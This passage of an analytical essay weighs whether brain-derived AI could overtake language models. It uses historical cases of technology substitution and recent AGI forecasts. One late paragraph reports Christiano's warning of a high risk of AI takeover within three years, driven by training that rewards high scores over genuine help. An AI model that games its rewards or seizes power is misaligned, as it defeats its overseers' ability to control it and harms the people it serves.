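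Today's AI chips specialise even further in this kind of multiplication. Hooker cites capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to correct faults in networks like AlexNet. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. When she wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers built for methods they expected to last. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that transformers could similarly crowd out models that draft a whole passage at once and then refine it.

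A brain-derived algorithm could easily be a poor fit for current chips. Hooker notes that the brain learns through local changes and does not seem to run its entire network for every input, and current chips handle both poorly. Suppose such an algorithm ran at 1% of the speed of a well-suited one. Byrnes's training run would then need as much hardware time as an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of what GPT-4 took. A large company could afford that. A small laboratory with Byrnes's ten chips would wait almost four years instead of two weeks, and might give up after one failure. Unsuitable chips would therefore delay the discovery of the algorithm much more than they would delay scaling it up.

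This is also a reason to give somewhat less weight to the poor record of brain-derived algorithms, though it's hard to know how much less. Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the supporters of any failed idea can blame the chips. Researchers also have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The Stockfish developers instead chose a neural network that suited the processors their users already had.

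### Why these cases may mislead

Challengers that succeeded are better remembered than those that failed. Capsule networks, for example, had a famous inventor and a clear argument but never displaced anything. Nobody has a full list of serious challengers, so the success rate is unknown. Three successes would be a rate of 60% among five challengers but 3% among a hundred. The three cases also aren't independent, because each was a victory for neural networks and the same improvement in chips helped all of them.

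Each challenger also replaced knowledge that people had written or pieced together by hand with something a network learned. Language models already learn most of their knowledge from data, so a successor can't win the same way and would have to learn better than they do.

The incumbents were small. Only 21 teams entered the ImageNet competition in its first three years combined. Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students formed after winning it, less than a twentieth of what LeCun's new company has reportedly raised. In chess, the challenger had more resources than the incumbent. DeepMind used thousands of Google's specialised chips against a program written by volunteers. A brain-derived project would have fewer resources than the language model developers it was challenging.

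Image recognition and translation had also almost stopped improving under the old methods, while Stockfish was still improving and survived. Alexander argues similarly in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that new methods have taken over when old ones could no longer turn more computation into better results. Three cases can't establish a rule, but language models are improving quickly, so in this respect they look more like Stockfish.

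None of the incumbents could do research; a phrase table, for example, could not suggest a better way to translate. Stockfish came closest, since its evaluations of millions of positions helped train the network that made its hand-written rules obsolete. Language models could do far more to help develop a successor.

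## Late starters and incumbents in other industries

Three contests within AI are too few to show how often a late technology overtakes one that is still improving. Business researchers have studied this in other industries by listing every technology sold in a market, including the ones that failed.

### How often newcomers overtake

Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, followed 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory and painkillers, for about 50 years on average. They counted a technology as new only if it relied on a different scientific principle, so LEDs were a new technology but an incandescent bulb with a better filament was not. They checked whether each technology eventually outperformed the best existing one on the measure most buyers cared about, and whether a company selling it became bigger in that market than the old leader.

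Of the 36 technologies, 45% did neither, 33% overtook only on performance, and 22% did both. Brain-derived AI belongs with the technologies that performed worse than the incumbent when they entered the market. Going by the published percentages, there were 17 of these, and six of them (35%) eventually overtook the incumbent on performance.

All 17 technologies had already reached the market, so this rate applies only to methods that have been discovered and validated. In the earlier worked example, the challenger had a 16% chance against language models five years from AGI, assuming any method discovered in time would win. If only 35% of such methods overtake language models, the chance falls to about 6%. This is still an overestimate, because the 17 technologies had decades to overtake incumbents.

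Companies already in the market introduced about half of the technologies that started behind, and they accounted for 62% of the cases in which a new technology produced a new market leader. A company that now sells language models could therefore own a brain-derived algorithm that beats them.

Progress was also uneven. In an earlier study of 14 technologies, published in 2005, Sood and Tellis found long flat periods broken by sudden jumps, rather than the S-curve that the standard theory predicted (slow progress, then fast, then slow again near a limit). Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated, lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, and regained it after almost 20 years. A flat year or two for language models would therefore be weak evidence that they had reached their limit.

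### Jumps and hidden trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. Ten events each advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its previous pace, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any year, or about 1% per decade. By this method, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend.

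Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess that a third of those would pass the stricter test implies a rate of 8%.

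Some of the jumps happened because a new technology couldn't compete for a record until it met a separate requirement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners. But no aeroplane could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had a range of about 1,600 miles, so years of gains in speed had no effect on that record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

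This is good evidence for Byrnes's expectation that a new method will look useless until shortly before it wins. But anyone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Nobody has yet published a comparable trend for brain-derived algorithms.

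### Better machines that took a decade to win

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied all ten new generations of machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer lines than the dominant generation from the start, and customers wanted finer lines because they make better chips. Some still took more than a decade to become the best seller, and three never did.

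Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to whether the new machine needed new masks and resists, and to how much the old one could still improve.

| | Old machine could improve little | Old machine could improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| New machine used existing masks and resists | 3 years on average (4 cases) | 7 years (1 case) |
| New machine needed new ones | Never took over (2 cases) | More than 11 years on average (3 cases) |

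One generation of lithography machines, which used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, took 11 years to become dominant. For years, no resist reacted strongly enough to the new light. Meanwhile, engineers improved the masks for the older machines, which made those machines harder to displace.

The explanation fits all ten cases, but partly because Adner and Kapoor judged an old machine's room for improvement by how much it later improved, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

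Language models appear to have a lot of room to improve, so a brain-derived algorithm that needed new chips and new training environments would resemble the slowest group. If it ran well on a gaming chip, as Byrnes expects, the seven-year case would be the better comparison. However, these figures measure the time to win a market, and a machine could pass a technical threshold, such as printing the finest lines in the world, before it outsold its rivals. Missing complements delay such a threshold only if the technology can't work without them. The lack of a suitable resist did stop factories from printing finer lines, and the lack of a suitable training environment could stop an AI from learning, but a lack of customers would not.

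### The jet engine and a limit known in advance

Piston engines were improving quickly when jet engines overtook them. Rolls-Royce roughly doubled the power of its Merlin engine, to about 2,000 horsepower, between the mid-1930s and the end of the Second World War. The historian Edward Constant, whose 1980 book on the jet engine Adner and Kapoor cite, credits such gains partly to companies that supplied better parts, fuels and lubricants.

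Constant argued that the inventors of the jet were responding to a "presumptive anomaly". This is a situation in which an existing technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something very different would do much better. For aircraft, those conditions were high speeds. Drag rises with roughly the square of speed, so going from 400 to 600 miles an hour takes at least 2.25 times as much thrust. A propeller's thrust falls as speed rises:

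thrust = propeller efficiency × engine power / speed

A 2,000-horsepower engine driving an 80% efficient propeller gives about 1,500 pounds of thrust at 400 miles an hour and 1,000 pounds at 600. Actual thrust at 600 is even lower, because the propeller's tips lose efficiency near the speed of sound. A jet's thrust depends much less on speed, and Germany's Jumo 004 jet engine produced nearly 2,000 pounds in 1944.

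Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry showed no interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. His first engine ran in 1937. Hans von Ohain was working on the same idea independently in Germany, and an aircraft with his engine flew in August 1939, four months after a piston-engined Messerschmitt had set a speed record of 469 miles an hour. The jet-powered Messerschmitt 262 entered service in 1944 with a top speed of about 540, around 100 faster than the Mustang, the best-known American fighter. In November 1945 a British jet set a record of 606. The 1939 piston-engine record stood until 1969, by which time few people were trying to break it. A modified wartime fighter then raised it by 13 miles an hour.

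Byrnes's argument from the brain has the same form as Constant's anomaly. He expects language models to fall short at long-term concept-building, much as propellers would at high speed. His evidence that an alternative can work is stronger than Whittle's was, because brains already exist and jet aircraft did not. But Byrnes has no design, as Whittle did. Engineers could also estimate from aerodynamics the rough speed at which propellers would stop being useful, while Byrnes's theory gives no task length or test score at which language models should stop improving.

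### Forecasts of the end of optical lithography

Engineers had a formula for the limits of lithography too. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced how they used it to predict the end of printing with light, and why they were wrong for so long. The smallest line a machine can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k depends on the resist and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). This gave a limit of 1.44 microns. They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over before 1990.

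The limit on the aperture seemed firm because a larger aperture leaves less room for focusing error. The depth over which the image stays sharp is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the width of the smallest line. With k at 1, that requires an aperture of no more than 0.5/3, or 0.167.

Every assumption except the wavelength then stopped holding. Nikon and Canon built lenses with much larger apertures. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the line width, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better resists and process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. At the same 0.24-micron wavelength, an aperture of 0.5 and a k of 0.5 give lines of 0.24 microns, one sixth of the predicted limit.

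When Henderson wrote, experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected light to be replaced at the leading edge within three or four years. They were wrong again, as engineers eventually used light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns, with water between the lens and the wafer, to print lines about 0.04 microns wide in a single exposure. Chipmakers only began mass production with a successor, extreme ultraviolet light, around 2019.

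IBM had by then spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, blames the technology's failure mostly on the false assumption that light could not print lines narrower than 0.25 microns. The lines that X-ray machines had to print also kept getting narrower. The first machines were designed to print lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they needed to print lines of about 0.1 microns to replace light.

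The forecasts about propellers and lenses both came from valid physics, but they differed in what engineers could change. Better fuel could not alter the speed of sound, whereas the 3-to-1 rule for focus was only a convention. Byrnes's argument about language models depends heavily on their weights being frozen, a choice developers can change. That makes his limit look more like the one for lenses, unless updating the weights turns out not to help.

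### Disk drives and customers nobody wanted

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed his theory of disruptive innovation largely from the history of disk drives. In the late 1970s, makers of mainframe computers bought drives with 14-inch disks and wanted 300 to 400 megabytes of storage. New companies started selling 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers had no use for these, but makers of the smaller minicomputers did. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40% a year, while the capacity mainframe buyers wanted grew by about 15%. By the mid-1980s the small drives were good enough for cheaper mainframes, and the companies that specialised in 14-inch drives eventually left the business.

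The same thing happened to 8-inch drives. In 1981 a 5.25-inch drive cost $200 per megabyte, compared with $50 for an 8-inch one, and took five times as long to find data. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, so it suited desktop computers.

The 14-inch drives had kept improving by about 22% a year, but they lost because customers no longer needed the extra capacity. A cheap AI system might likewise win customers by being good enough for most office work, but that wouldn't make it AGI. The drives' history matters for the race to AGI because customers the incumbents had ignored paid for the challenger's early development.

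Sood and Tellis doubt that Christensen's pattern is common. Only 12% of the technologies that started behind were cheaper than the incumbent, and they estimated with a statistical model that starting behind made a technology less likely to produce a new market leader. But the evidence is thin, because only eight technologies produced a new market leader, and by the published percentages five of those had started behind. They also count all magnetic disks as one technology, so Christensen's own examples aren't among their challengers.

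They did confirm that a technology that started at a lower price was more likely to overtake. That would help brain-like AI if it were as cheap to train as Byrnes expects.

### Whether threatened incumbents speed up

A popular claim is that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after steamships appeared than in the previous 300. The "sailing ship effect" is the idea that companies deliberately speed up work on an old technology when a new one threatens it. If the effect is real, language models might improve even faster once a serious challenger appears.

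Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly model cases of the sailing ship effect, found it in neither, and argued that it is rare if it happens at all. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, checked the original story and found that merchant sailing ships modernised before steam became an effective competitor. Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, still defends the effect as a useful concept.

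The sailing ship effect, in which an old technology improves because a new one threatens it, is hard to establish because the old technology may be improving for other reasons. Adner and Kapoor found that one generation of lithography machines had a six-year burst of improvement after its successor went on sale. That fits the effect, but lens-making was advancing anyway. *The legend about sailing ship effects* applies the idea to carmakers that improved petrol engines while electric cars were emerging, but emission rules were also pushing them to do so.

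The head-start argument doesn't depend on this effect. Language-model companies already compete fiercely with each other, so they probably couldn't work much harder in response to a new kind of rival.

### Lock-in

An inferior technology can also win because people adopted it first. In a 1989 paper, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten. The first user chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next user, so everyone chooses A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34.

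Arthur also considered users with different tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose some users value technology A 10 points more than technology B, others value B 10 points more than A, and each adopter of a technology adds 0.5 points to its value. If A happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and B never gets another user. The order in which early users happen to arrive can therefore decide which technology wins.

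Language models benefit from this kind of feedback. Hooker's hardware lottery is one example. Another is that students learn the software that language models use. If brain-derived AI is technology B, researchers who each choose the most productive method today might never develop it far enough to learn that it is.

But the users in Arthur's model consider only what a technology is worth now and can't pay others to adopt B early. Investors can pay for early adoption, as they have done for LeCun's company. Lock-in also requires that a technology improve as more people adopt it. A small team with the right algorithm would need no other users, so lock-in is a risk to Byrnes's method mainly before it is discovered, when too few people may be looking for it.

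### Conditions for overtaking

These cases suggest three things that can defeat a head start. If the incumbent's method has a ceiling below AGI, the incumbent never reaches AGI. A niche market shortens the search for a new method and keeps that search funded, because customers there buy weak early versions. If the late starter improves faster than the incumbent, it needs less time to catch up.

| | Ceiling on the incumbent | Who paid for early versions | Faster improvement |
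|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | Yes, at high speeds | Governments at war | Yes |
| X-ray lithography | Predicted far too early | IBM and other large companies | No |
| Small disk drives | No, but buyers had enough capacity | Makers of smaller computers | Yes |
| Brain-derived AI | Disputed | Investors and research funders | Expected by Byrnes, not yet observed |

X-ray lithography had plenty of money, but optical lithography hadn't reached a ceiling and X-ray lithography wasn't improving faster, and it failed. A niche therefore isn't enough unless the incumbent reaches a ceiling or the late starter improves faster. The strongest candidate for a ceiling on language models is their lack of lasting learning, but the history of lithography shows that an unsolved problem may not be a permanent limit.

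Robotics is the most plausible niche for brain-derived AI, since robots have to adapt to places that no text describes. But language models are already learning to control robots, whereas small disk drives at first had little competition in the minicomputer market. A brain-derived system might do better in a cheap device that learns one user's habits without connecting to a data centre.

At their current pace, language models would reach a 2,000-hour time horizon on METR's measure in 22 months. To match that, a challenger with a one-hour horizon today would need 11 doublings, one every two months, so it would have to improve about 1.8 times as fast as language models. If it reached one hour a year from now, it would have to improve 3.8 times as fast. The same reasoning applies to any fixed target.

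An ordinary research programme is unlikely to keep up that pace for long, but Byrnes's method could if he is right about how quickly it would learn. His argument therefore depends on either language models reaching a limit or brain-derived AI catching up faster than small disk drives, which took years to do so.

### Famous winners and first arrivals

The jet engine, the small disk drive and most of the sudden inventions on Byrnes's list are famous because they overtook something. X-ray lithography didn't, and far fewer people have heard of it. Even the complete counts leave out many failures. Sood and Tellis included only technologies that reached the market, and Adner and Kapoor left out two kinds of lithography machine that never left the laboratory. If only one in three serious challengers reaches the market, and 35% of those that start behind go on to overtake, the overall success rate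 is about 12%.

But most of these studies measure how technologies win markets, which usually takes much longer than reaching a threshold first. Sood and Tellis found that a new market leader typically emerged about ten years after the new technology overtook the old one on performance, and incandescent bulbs outsold better lamps for decades. Aeroplanes first carried more passengers across the Atlantic than ships in the late 1950s, almost 40 years after Alcock and Brown's flight.

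A brain-derived system could likewise reach AGI in a laboratory while nearly all customers kept using language models, because companies would have built their software around them. Someone judging the race by revenue might think for years that language models had won.

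## What experts, forecasters and investors expect

Researchers, forecasters and investors have seen much of this evidence. Their opinions are useful where they know something that public tests and past contests don't show, though many of them have money at stake.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of its community in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) took this as support for LeCun, who had said the month before that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI.

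The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Most (67%) worked mainly in universities, and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered questions on reasoning, and 31% on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

The question also covered every current approach to AI, not just language models, but it was only about scaling them. Someone who expects the first AGI to be a language model with a new kind of memory should answer "unlikely", because adding the memory isn't scaling. Many respondents probably had additions in mind. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Language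 models that write and run programs already use something similar to symbolic techniques.

The survey is therefore evidence that bigger training runs alone won't lead to AGI, but it doesn't show whether developers can incorporate the missing ideas. It is also old, since AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models had just appeared.

### Dates for AGI

The most careful recent survey of expected dates for AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile employee on at least 90%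 of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

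This definition requires more than the ability to do the full range of cognitive work people can. A language model that matched an average employee in every office job would fail it, and so would one that beat the best employees but cost ten times as much. The panel might also take years to agree.

Small changes in a survey's wording can move its forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asking some when machines would outperform people at every task and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second group's in 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that surveys may attract researchers who are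 optimistic about AI, and that nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly.

People outside AI research often give earlier dates. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, whose median best guess was 2032 (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual report on AI, forecasts an even earlier date. The last of his nine predictions from October 2026 is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to grade the prediction, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI. By the definition in the *Nature* comment that declared AGI already here, the prediction had come true before he made it. Benaich graded two of the report's ten predictions from the year before as right, five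 as partly right and three as wrong.

| Who, and when they answered | What they were forecasting | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top employees at an affordable cost | 2050, if it happens this century |
| National security professionals, 2026 | AGI | 2032 |
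| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

News reports often give only the early end of a forecast. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Experts can think this and still have a much later best guess. The researchers who gave 2047 as their even-odds date in 2023 also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

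All these forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, and a date only partly reveals what kind of AI the forecaster expects. Someone who says 2028 almost certainly has language models in mind, because two years leave little time to discover, validate and scale up another method. A forecaster who says 2050 may expect slow improvement in language models or a new method. Greenblatt's 65% for language models is useful because he directly addressed which kind of AI would get there, but it is one person's guess.

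### How forecasts moved during 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, update their forecasts several times a year. They predict when AI will reach a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

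Their reasons included METR's revised measurements, new models that had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo's new estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need, from an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years to the same chance on tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new pace, so the lower requirement could account for roughly a third of the shift in his forecast.

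In August the same group moved its dates slightly earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate u, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly u − 1 doubles, since u = 1 means AI gives no help. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and u − 1 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months. This method avoids having to infer AI's usefulness from test results, but it applies only to software, and an Automated Coder could still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job over several months.

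The larger expert panel's views changed much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 15% of people raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much.

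AI had nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

### How well forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that interpreting a company leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

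Todd's own forecasts were among the faster ones, but he still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September 2026. The worst miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI did it 28 years earlier than that.

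Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. AGI is about doing people's work, so any decision to move AGI dates earlier should take account of these accurate forecasts as well as the inaccurate ones about tests. Neither set settles the question, because companies can take years to use an ability that already exists. Still, people who were surprised by AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 should put less trust in their sense of what language models can't do, including those who expect a new method to be necessary.

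### What prominent researchers think is missing

On Sequoia Capital's podcast in October 2026, Sutton said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He gave no test that would produce this number, so it is best read as a judgment that most of the important parts are missing. He also called synthetic data "a big mistake" and objected to being treated as a radical, arguing that all learning used to mean continual learning. His company, Oak Lab, will benefit if investors agree with him.

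LeCun repeated his case against language models in July 2026, as Dina reported, and he has a similar stake in AMI Labs. But he held much the same view in early 2025, when he still worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. His stake can't explain why he formed the opinion, though it may make him slower to change it.

Jerry Tworek, who used to work on reasoning models at OpenAI, has said that reinforcement learning has not brought AGI. He knows more than most outsiders about what was tried. But his statement is about results so far, and reinforcement learning may still lead to AGI.

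Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has guessed that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs. If each is as big as the transformer, the waiting-time rule gives a 50% chance of one within 9 years and of two within about 22 years, because the chance of two in a given period is the square of the chance of one. The rule doesn't account for help from AI, which Google DeepMind has in abundance. The company could add such breakthroughs to its existing models, so his estimate supports absorption at least as well as replacement.

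Christiano is much more alarmed about the near future. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people. Only language-model systems are anywhere near capable of a takeover today, so he must expect them or something they help to build to become extremely powerful by 2029. His warning doesn't give a date for AGI, because an AI might be able to seize power while still being bad at some kinds of work. "High risk" could also mean 20% or 60%.

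Leaders of language-model companies have the largest stake. In early 2025 Fortune reported that Amodei thought AGI "could come as early as 2026", and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and energy. Their stake is a reason to be suspicious of their predictions, but Todd's comparison shows that they were closer to the truth than most people without one. They also see unreleased models before anyone else.

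### Money and people on each side

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, which Todd compares with the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. At that rate the two companies took in $1 billion, the reported size of LeCun's first funding round, about every four days. Much of that revenue pays for running the models rather than for research, but the gap is still enormous. LeCun's company isn't working on a brain-derived algorithm in the strict sense, so its money doesn't count toward Byrnes's side.

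Byrnes concedes that a new method will struggle to get attention until it can do something language models can't, but he expects it to need very little money. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, $1 billion would pay for 1,000 researcher-years, more than 30 times his highest estimate of the work needed after the first striking results. It would also pay for 5,000 training runs at $200,000 each, which one commenter calculated as the cost of a human lifetime's worth of computation.

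These figures address the objection only for the final stage. The discovery has to come first, and nobody knows how much it will cost. A shortage of money means fewer people looking for it, fewer experiments on animals' brains and fewer second attempts at ideas that failed once. Even if Byrnes is right that a small team will finish the work quickly, decades could pass before anyone starts it.

### What investment measures

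Investors choose what they expect to be profitable, which can differ from what they think is most likely to reach AGI. Suppose an investor gives language models a 20% chance of reaching AGI in 5 years and a new method a 60% chance of getting there first in 20 years. Either success would be worth $100 billion, and the investor discounts future money by 10% a year. The bet on language models is worth about $12.4 billion and the bet on the new method about $8.9 billion. The investor would put more money into language models even while believing that the new method was three times as likely to win. Any earnings from language models in the meantime would widen the gap.

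Investors might also refuse to fund a cheap method, even if it was likely to succeed, because they might keep little of the profit. If a small laboratory can train Byrnes's system on ten chips, so can its competitors once they learn how.

Share prices also respond to many other things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, recalls that in November the stock market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Around the same time, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone judging progress by share prices would have concluded that AGI had become more distant.

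Revenue is better evidence of what language models can do now. Customers pay for work they find useful, which supports the coverage premise. Lifland and colleagues consider revenue one possible basis for forecasting automation. But a company can earn a great deal from a system that never learns on the job, just as airlines did from propeller aircraft. In 2018, when OpenAI published its first GPT model, spending on text predictors was tiny, so a forecaster who relied on spending would have overlooked them.

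The way language-model companies divide their own research budgets would be more revealing, because they see their own unreleased results and would lose the most from betting on the wrong method. If one of them moved a large share of its best researchers to systems that don't learn by predicting text, while its existing models were still selling well, that would be stronger evidence for a challenger than another billion dollars from outside investors.
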